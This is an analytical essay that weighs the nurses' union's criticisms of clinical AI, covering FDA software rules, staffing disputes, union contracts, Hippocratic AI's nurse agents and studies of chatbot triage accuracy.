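On January 6, 2026, the FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions, mostly in the industry's favor. It had previously objected to software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it will now use "enforcement discretion," meaning it will not enforce the device rules, when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for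 Digital Health and Wellness* reports that the FDA will do the same for some prediction software. On January 7, the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. Commissioner Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." The FDA did not ask for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, called unusual for changes of this size.

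Mahon described the gap in regulation accurately in 2024, and it is wider now. The FDA can still oversee software for time-critical use, according to JD Supra's *(Don’t Fear) the Regulator*, and sepsis alerts are an obvious candidate. Programs that set staffing levels are much less likely to come under FDA oversight, although NNU considers them a danger to patients.

The exemption also assumes that clinicians are free to disagree with the software, a weakness Mahon did not raise in these interviews. The FDA judges a product by its maker's intended use, but a hospital can later write a protocol that requires nurses to follow the alert. The software then drives the decision even though the maker has changed nothing.

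Because the exemption is in a statute, the FDA could not meet NNU's demand by itself. The union has also been lobbying the states. In 2026 it applauded two California AI bills that had passed out of committee. In North Carolina that July, National Nurses United (2026) called for enforceable measures to keep care decisions with patients and health professionals. It also called for a statewide moratorium on data centers, an issue largely separate from the safety of clinical tools such as sepsis alerts.

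### Immediate withdrawal and the "middle ground"

Mahon wanted hospitals to act without waiting for new laws. Mahon told Fierce Healthcare that tools failing the precautionary principle "need to be discontinued immediately". The union thought few algorithms, if any, would pass. Mahon also asked why nurses should have to find a middle ground that "requires us to quantify an acceptable loss of human life."

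It's a powerful line, but withdrawing a tool can also lead to deaths. If CONCERN works elsewhere as well as it did in the trial, a hospital that switched it off could expect about one more death for every 250 patients on those units, whether or not anyone did the calculation. NNU's own campaigns involve similar compromises. One nurse for every patient would presumably be safer than one for every four, but in Ohio Mahon proposed a limit of three to four patients per nurse, because hospitals can't hire an unlimited number of nurses.

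The demand makes more sense for something like the first Epic model, which hospitals were using widely before outsiders found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. Those hospitals were already accepting some loss of life, and they hadn't measured it. Wells and Park found that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for a tool's errors. A sensible rule might be to withdraw tools that have failed an independent test, test the others quickly, and let nurses overrule any of them in the meantime. This would probably save more lives than either extreme.

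### "Automate, de-skill and ultimately replace"

Mahon told the AP that "the entire ecosystem is designed to automate, de-skill and ultimately replace caregivers," and that hospitals had been waiting for something that looked legitimate enough to do it. Deskilling means breaking skilled work into simple tasks that need less training or judgment. She told Fierce Healthcare that AI reduces patient care to "tasking" and that the way companies market it reflects a long habit of undervaluing women's work. If a hospital sees nursing as a list of tasks, it can give those tasks to cheaper staff or to software. Mahon told Healthcare Brew that "the claim of intelligence" was new, because vendors now say their products can do the part that takes judgment.

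Hospitals say they are short of nurses and are trying to help the ones they have. By one estimate in the AP report, more than 100,000 nurses left the workforce during the pandemic, and the government expects over 190,000 openings a year through 2032. At the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences, staff make hundreds of calls a week to prepare patients for surgery, but many patients only answer in the evening. Since January 2025 an AI assistant has contacted patients, collected their records and summarized them for staff. Henry Ford Health's *New virtual nurses provide extra layer of support for patients* (2025) describes another approach, in which human nurses on a screen help with admissions, discharges and safety checks so that bedside nurses have more time for direct care. Henry Ford expects Michigan to be 19 percent short of registered nurses by 2037, and plans to introduce virtual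 nurses at all 13 of its acute care hospitals.

NNU replies that hospitals should hire more nurses and give each of them fewer patients. Job openings don't prove a shortage, since they include posts that nurses left because the work was unbearable. Wells and Park, who agree with the union on this, point out that health care is the leading driver of American job growth. But that growth also complicates Mahon's claim that hospitals are replacing caregivers, because any replacement doesn't yet show in the sector's total employment, although the total could hide losses in particular jobs.

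Some people clearly want AI to do nurses' work. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said at a confirmation hearing that "you cannot distinguish" one clinic's AI nurse from a human being, according to Mills Rodrigo, and the company Hippocratic AI once advertised its assistants at $9 an hour. But statements from a politician and a vendor are poor evidence of what hospitals intend. Collins, the nursing dean, told the AP that it would be "foolish to turn our back on this completely", and that AI should add to nurses' care without replacing the human element. Many hospitals would say the same, so their staffing decisions are better evidence of their intentions.

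### The Montefiore layoffs

In July 2026 Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, laid off all 12 nurses in its utilization review department, who determined whether patients needed care and whether insurance covered it. In Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* (2026), Marilyn Shuler, who had worked at Montefiore for almost 40 years, said that when the nurses returned in February from the largest nurses' strike in the city's history, they had to use Datavant, a program that helps send patient information to insurers. They assumed it was there to clear the backlog from the strike, but managers told them to keep using it after the backlog was gone. In May a union representative told them that the hospital planned to eliminate their jobs.

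Montefiore denied replacing the nurses with Datavant and called the union's claims "inaccurate and misleading." A spokesperson described the software as a nonclinical program for paperwork but did not address whether it used AI. Datavant's website calls the product an AI platform. Most importantly, the hospital did not say who now does the work of the 12 nurses. The order of events supports the nurses' account but doesn't prove it. Even if they are right, they had a desk job, largely reviewing and sending information, so its loss doesn't show that software can replace a nurse at the bedside.

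There is less evidence on deskilling, partly because people use the word in two senses. Mahon uses it to mean that employers break up the job. Joe-Ann Fergus, executive director of the Massachusetts Nurses Association, also worries that clinicians who rely on AI early in their careers will never learn to work without it. Fergus told Cuffari (2026), in *US Nursing Strikes Highlight Systemic Challenges*, that clinicians who "cannot truly question the output" put patients at risk. This would undermine the usual safeguard of having a nurse check the software's work. Checking also takes time, so a tool bought to reduce nurses' workload may increase it.

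### Contract clauses and other organizations

NNU and its affiliates have written limits on AI into some contracts. The 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in Asheville, North Carolina, bars the hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to NNU's account in Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. The two sides settled it during Hurricane Helene, when the hospital lost power for several days and nurses had to chart on paper. Nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital won the weaker right to review AI before the hospital introduces it. Kane, the executive director of the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA), called this a first for nurses' contracts in the state.

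Montefiore's nurses belong to NYSNA, which is part of NNU. In a press quotation collected by Bridgehead Communications, a colleague on the union's executive committee said the layoffs violated the contract that the nurses had just won by striking. A contract gives the union grounds to fight layoffs, but this one did not prevent them.

Mills Rodrigo found that NNU objected to workplace AI earlier than most American unions and was more critical of it. Many others ask for a role in introducing the technology rather than rejecting it. Another health care union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers, was in a contract dispute with Kaiser over AI in January 2026, according to This Machine Kills' *The Fight Over AI Use in Mental Healthcare* (2026). The tone also varies within NNU. The Minnesota Nurses Association (2025), an NNU affiliate, told state senators that AI could improve diagnosis and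 streamline work before it set out its concerns. Its president, Chris Rubesch, told Public News Service (2025) that the union's nurses didn't oppose AI innovation, but that computers commonly misread heart rhythms and can't replace human decisions at critical moments. NYSNA's members don't all agree with their leaders either. Kane complained of hearing nurses repeat "our bosses' line" that automation and virtual nursing could relieve overwork.

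The American Nurses Association, which wants nurses to lead AI's development, is further from Mahon's position. Brad Goettl, chief nursing officer of its umbrella organization, the American Nurses Enterprise, wants bedside nurses to have a say in how hospitals use AI (Hagland, 2026, *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*). Goettl also discussed the extra work that a new tool can add to a nurse's shift, a complaint NNU's members would recognize. The main difference is that Goettl wants nurses to have a voice in the decision, whereas NNU wants the right to bargain over whether the hospital adopts the technology at all.

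In practice NNU is more flexible than Mahon's remark about the middle ground suggests. The Mission Hospital clause allows AI that the union approves, so the union has to decide which risks are acceptable. Cathy Kennedy, the NNU president, told Healthcare Brew that part of her would like blood pressure, temperature and heart rate to go into the record automatically.

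## A recorded conversation on chatbots presented as nurses

Mahon's longest known public statement on AI is an hour-long episode of the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, which Bender and Hanna recorded on July 22, 2024. The hosts use the show to mock exaggerated claims about AI. Nobody in the conversation took the companies' side, so Mahon faced no hard questions. It's also easy to mix up who said what. For example, Hanna, not Mahon, told nurses who help test such software to "please stop scabbing", and Bender gave most of the explanations of how language models work.

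The three were discussing a Forbes article by Robert Pearl, a physician and former chief executive of the Permanente Medical Group. Pearl wrote about Hippocratic AI, a company that sells AI healthcare agents, programs based on a language model that talk with patients about their care. The company advertised them at under $9 an hour, which Pearl compared with US nurses' median pay of $39.05 an hour. He also repeated the company's claims that the agents were 16 percent better than nurses at identifying how a medication affects lab results, 24 percent more accurate at detecting toxic doses of over-the-counter drugs, and 43 percent better at spotting over-the-counter drugs that are bad for a patient's condition.

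### Hippocratic AI's figures

Mahon doubted these numbers because the company hadn't shared its source. In fact it had published one in March 2024, and a listener posted the link late in the recording. In Mukherjee, Gamble and colleagues (2024), *Polaris*, the company's researchers describe the system behind the agents and compare it with nurses on five tasks:

| Task | Polaris | Nurses | Advertised advantage |
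|---|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter drugs that the patient's condition rules out | 89% | 46% | 43% |
| Toxic doses of over-the-counter drugs | 82% | 58% | 24% |
| Effects of medications on lab results | 80% | 63% | 16% |
| Comparing a lab result with the normal range | 96% | 94% | none |
| Checking whether the patient takes the prescribed dose | 94% | 92% | none |

The advertised figures are differences in percentage points (the third is off by one, probably because of rounding). Read as ordinary percentages, they understate the result, since 89 is almost twice 46. But the company advertised only the three largest gaps. On the other two tasks the nurses scored about the same as Polaris, and on prescribed doses GPT-4, a general-purpose model included for comparison, scored higher than both, at 97 percent.

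For these tests, the researchers took part of a conversation, added a final remark from the patient, and had nurses grade the system's reply. They don't explain how they tested the nurses they compared with the system. If those nurses had to answer from memory, the 46 percent figure is weak evidence of how they would do at work, where they can look up a drug.

Hippocratic AI's website also showed a "rating by nurses" for each agent. Mahon asked who these nurses were and joked that they might be other AI nurses. They may have been the nurses in the paper by Mukherjee and colleagues, who had more than 1,100 nurses and 130 physicians pose as patients on the phone and rate the calls. Sixty of the nurses also had calls with human nurses. The nurses found nothing incorrect in 97 percent of the Polaris calls and 81 percent of the human ones. They thought human nurses listened better, but Polaris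 got to know them better as people. But the raters knew when they were talking to software, and the researchers excluded anyone whose first calls lasted less than about four minutes, which may have removed some people who gave up in frustration.

### Drug interactions and the price of a nurse

Mahon's first argument was that looking up a drug interaction faster doesn't mean understanding it. She compared the software to the announcer who races through the side effects at the end of a drug commercial. A nurse has to know which item on the list matters for a particular patient, and that takes clinical experience and knowledge of the person. Mahon didn't object to the lookup itself, and said "Absolutely" when Bender suggested that a reliable, searchable drug handbook might be useful to nurses.

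Polaris could already do a little more than look things up. When a patient with high blood pressure mentioned taking Advil for headaches, it advised against the drug because of the blood pressure. But matching one drug to one recorded condition is fairly easy compared with deciding which of several facts is urgent. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure at this harder task by ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers. The chatbot noted that an asthma patient's raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of failing to breathe properly, but recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

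The best evidence against Mahon on this point is a study that Microsoft published in Science in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), its system, MAI-DxO, and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, deciding what questions to ask and what tests to order. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right in 83 percent and the physicians in 36 percent, even though the physicians had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent. The study compared the system with physicians rather than nurses and did not involve examining real patients. But Mahon's remark on the podcast that "we know AI isn't accurate" is now much too sweeping.

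Mahon's second argument was about the price. Mahon said that comparing $9 with $39 "completely erases everything else that nurses do," as if looking up drug interactions were the whole job. Greater accuracy doesn't answer that objection. Mukherjee and colleagues designed Polaris for low-risk phone calls that don't involve diagnosis, such as checking on patients after discharge, reviewing their medications and preparing them for a colonoscopy. Pearl's article wrongly described the agents as designed to make new diagnoses. Mahon noticed on the company's website that it did not consider its AI safe enough for diagnosis, and concluded that the company thought nursing was "fair game."

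For phone calls alone, the price comparison may be fair or even too generous to nurses. The investment research firm Sacra reports that hospitals pay the $9 only for time the agent spends with patients, whereas a nurse's wage also covers the time between calls. But hospitals that use the agents still have to pay nurses to take the calls the software hands over.

By March 2025 the company had dropped the $9 rate from its marketing, according to Euronews. It was still competing on price in November 2026, when it announced its newest model "With Lower Pricing" (Hippocratic AI, 2026). Mahon had complained that press releases promised an AI nurse without specifying what kind, although the law protects the title. Munjal Shah, the chief executive, now refuses to call an agent a nurse, according to NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*.

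### Patients who don't know what to ask

Mahon's third argument was that patients often lack the words to ask for what they need. A nurse can work out the problem even when the patient uses the wrong term. Mahon said that a chatbot gives the wrong answer when asked the wrong question, and that even a correct answer "may not be the correct answer for you."

This has held up best of Mahon's points about accuracy. In a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, language models did well on medical scenarios by themselves, but members of the public using the models did not. Other controlled studies have had similar results. Ramaswamy and colleagues note that people leave out symptoms and misapply even correct advice. The company's own trial calls were unlikely to reveal this problem, because nurses and doctors, who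 know what a nurse needs to hear, played the patients. The researchers did test one version of it by having nurses garble drug names, and Polaris identified the right drug 96 percent of the time.

Many people are now in the situation that worried Mahon. Pearl had predicted that AI would soon give reliable medical advice around the clock, and Mahon replied, "Not imminent." Less than 18 months later, in January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. Within weeks, OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using it for health information, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Mahon was wrong about how soon such advice would be available, though its reliability is still disputed.

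Ramaswamy and colleagues tested the service on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether relatives played down the symptoms. This gave 960 responses. In 52 percent of the responses to emergencies, the chatbot recommended waiting too long. When relatives played down the symptoms in borderline cases, it changed its recommendation 13 percent of the time instead of 3 percent. A banner with a suicide crisis line appeared in all 16 responses to a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none of the 16 when the message also included his normal lab results.

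The 52 percent figure comes from 64 responses about two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood), so it is not a general failure rate. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on strokes and three other textbook emergencies, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses.

The format of the test also affects the result. The original researchers made the chatbot choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same emergencies to six other models. The models underestimated the urgency in 17 percent of responses with the original format and 50 percent when they could answer freely, but every free answer counted as an error had recommended same-day care, which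 the researchers had to score as "within 24 to 48 hours." Many free answers also depended on the patient checking or reporting something, and a one-message test can't measure what happens next.

Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that models underestimated the urgency of between 8 percent (ChatGPT-5.5) and 22 percent (Grok 4.1) of high-risk breathing problems.

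None of these studies included nurses, who also make mistakes. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared triage decisions for about 1,500 children. ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians about the urgency of 76 percent of cases, nurses 53 percent, and Grok 3, another chatbot, 47 percent. The study treated the physicians' decisions as correct, so the results partly measure how closely nurses and chatbots think like physicians. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that nurses always judge better than software.

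Much of Mahon's third argument might not apply to a program that asks good follow-up questions. Microsoft's system asks questions, and Polaris asks a set list of them for worrying symptoms, then decides whether to transfer the call to a nurse. The important test is how well this works with real patients, which accuracy on complete written cases can't establish.

### A lifelike agent on a hospital's website

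The agents' realistic faces alarmed Mahon most. She described someone at home, nervous about the next day's procedure, who starts bleeding and doesn't know whether to go to the emergency department. This person may have poor eyesight and take the image for a real human. If the agent is on a hospital's website, the hospital's name makes it look more trustworthy. Mahon said people will think they are getting real help, "and they might die."

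None of the studies above measured how often patients mistake an agent for a person, so the size of this risk is unknown. But patients can't count on the software to sound unsure when it's wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots' ratings of their own confidence were high about 96 percent of the time, including for all 23 emergencies they missed.

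Companies have meanwhile made their agents more lifelike. An Israeli startup, Xoltar, sells humanlike avatars that hold video calls with patients, Euronews reported. Hippocratic AI's newest model, Polaris 6 Ultra, adds breaths, sighs and pauses to its speech, according to *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026). The "intuition" means that the model plans its next sentence and assesses how the patient feels while it is still speaking. These features may make calls more pleasant, but they also make the agent harder to tell from a nurse. Better accuracy would make patients' misplaced trust less dangerous but wouldn't correct it. Stating clearly at the start of every call that the caller is software would do more to address this part of Mahon's complaint.

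### The agents in use

Hospitals have adopted the agents on a large scale since the podcast. WellSpan Health, which Hanna named as one of Hippocratic AI's testing partners, agreed in July 2026 to expand their use across inpatient and outpatient care, according to Pennic's *WellSpan Health and Hippocratic AI Form Multi-Year Co-Development Partnership* (2026). By November, Hippocratic AI had data from more than 323 million patient conversations.

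The available safety figures come from the company, and they are good. Hippocratic AI put the clinical accuracy of the first Polaris at 96.79 percent and of the third at 99.38 percent. Pennic reported that in 2,778 real calls reviewed by clinicians, misheard medications or symptoms fell from 1.19 to 0.20 per 100 calls with the newest model. At that rate, a million calls would still include about 2,000 such errors, though many would be harmless. The company also advertises a "99.9% clinical safety record" over 200 million interactions in its AWS marketplace listing, *Hippocratic AI*. If this means that one interaction in a thousand was unsafe, about 200,000 were.

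According to the website in 2024, the software would bring in a human nurse "when appropriate." Mahon replied that this was "all the time." Hippocratic AI reports that the fourth version of Polaris handed over less than 1 percent of its calls, and the company presents this as a sign of how much the system can handle by itself. But the rate would also be low if the software were missing patients who needed a nurse, so the figure is not very useful without a count of those patients.

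Mahon's argument leaves out the benefit of an agent's call to patients whom nobody would otherwise call. Hippocratic AI describes a 78-year-old patient who had no follow-up care and a dangerously high blood pressure of 208/103. An agent obtained the reading and alerted a nurse. Mahon asked on the podcast, "Why don't we just hire people?" That's a fair question, but she is comparing the agents with a call from a nurse, while the company compares them with no call at all.

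The agents may suit some patients much better than others. Roschelle Fritz, of the nursing school at the University of California, Davis, told Euronews that very sick people receive most of the care in the United States, and questioned whether chatbots were suitable for them. According to NEJM AI Grand Rounds, Shah has acknowledged that in one use connected with hospice care, the technology did not give families the emotional support they needed.

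### Charting, the Muppet chef and the Ascension outage

Mahon also argued that charting and monitoring represent "a thought process" that goes beyond what is written down. The nurse decides what to look at and what to record. The CONCERN trial supports this, since its software predicted patients' decline from how often and when nurses charted. If software did the charting, that signal might disappear, even if every entry were accurate. Polaris 6 Ultra keeps a log of its plans, so clinicians can see which risks it flagged and which it put off. Reviewers can use the log to see how the software reached its answer, but not what a nurse in the room would have noticed.

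Mahon compared the whole approach to the Swedish Chef from the Muppets, who chops and sings and does everything people imagine a chef does, "but he's not actually cooking." In Mahon's view, developers copy what they think nurses do and miss the substance. The criticism fits the case of the hospice families well, but not that of the patient with high blood pressure, who got what a nurse's call is meant to provide.

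Mahon's last major argument was that computer systems fail. Mahon said the Ascension hospital system lost access to its electronic records for almost six weeks in spring 2024, affecting 140 hospitals. AI that draws on those records would have lost its data too, Mahon argued, and patients "would have been in so much trouble" without skilled people there to figure things out. Polaris, for example, takes patients' prescriptions and past lab results from the record, so it could not check a dose against the chart during an outage.

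Better accuracy doesn't help with this and may make it worse. The more reliable the software is, the more tempted a hospital will be to keep fewer nurses, and the less practice those nurses will get at working without it. A hospital could still use the agents on an ordinary day, but it would need enough nurses who can take over for weeks at a time, working from paper.
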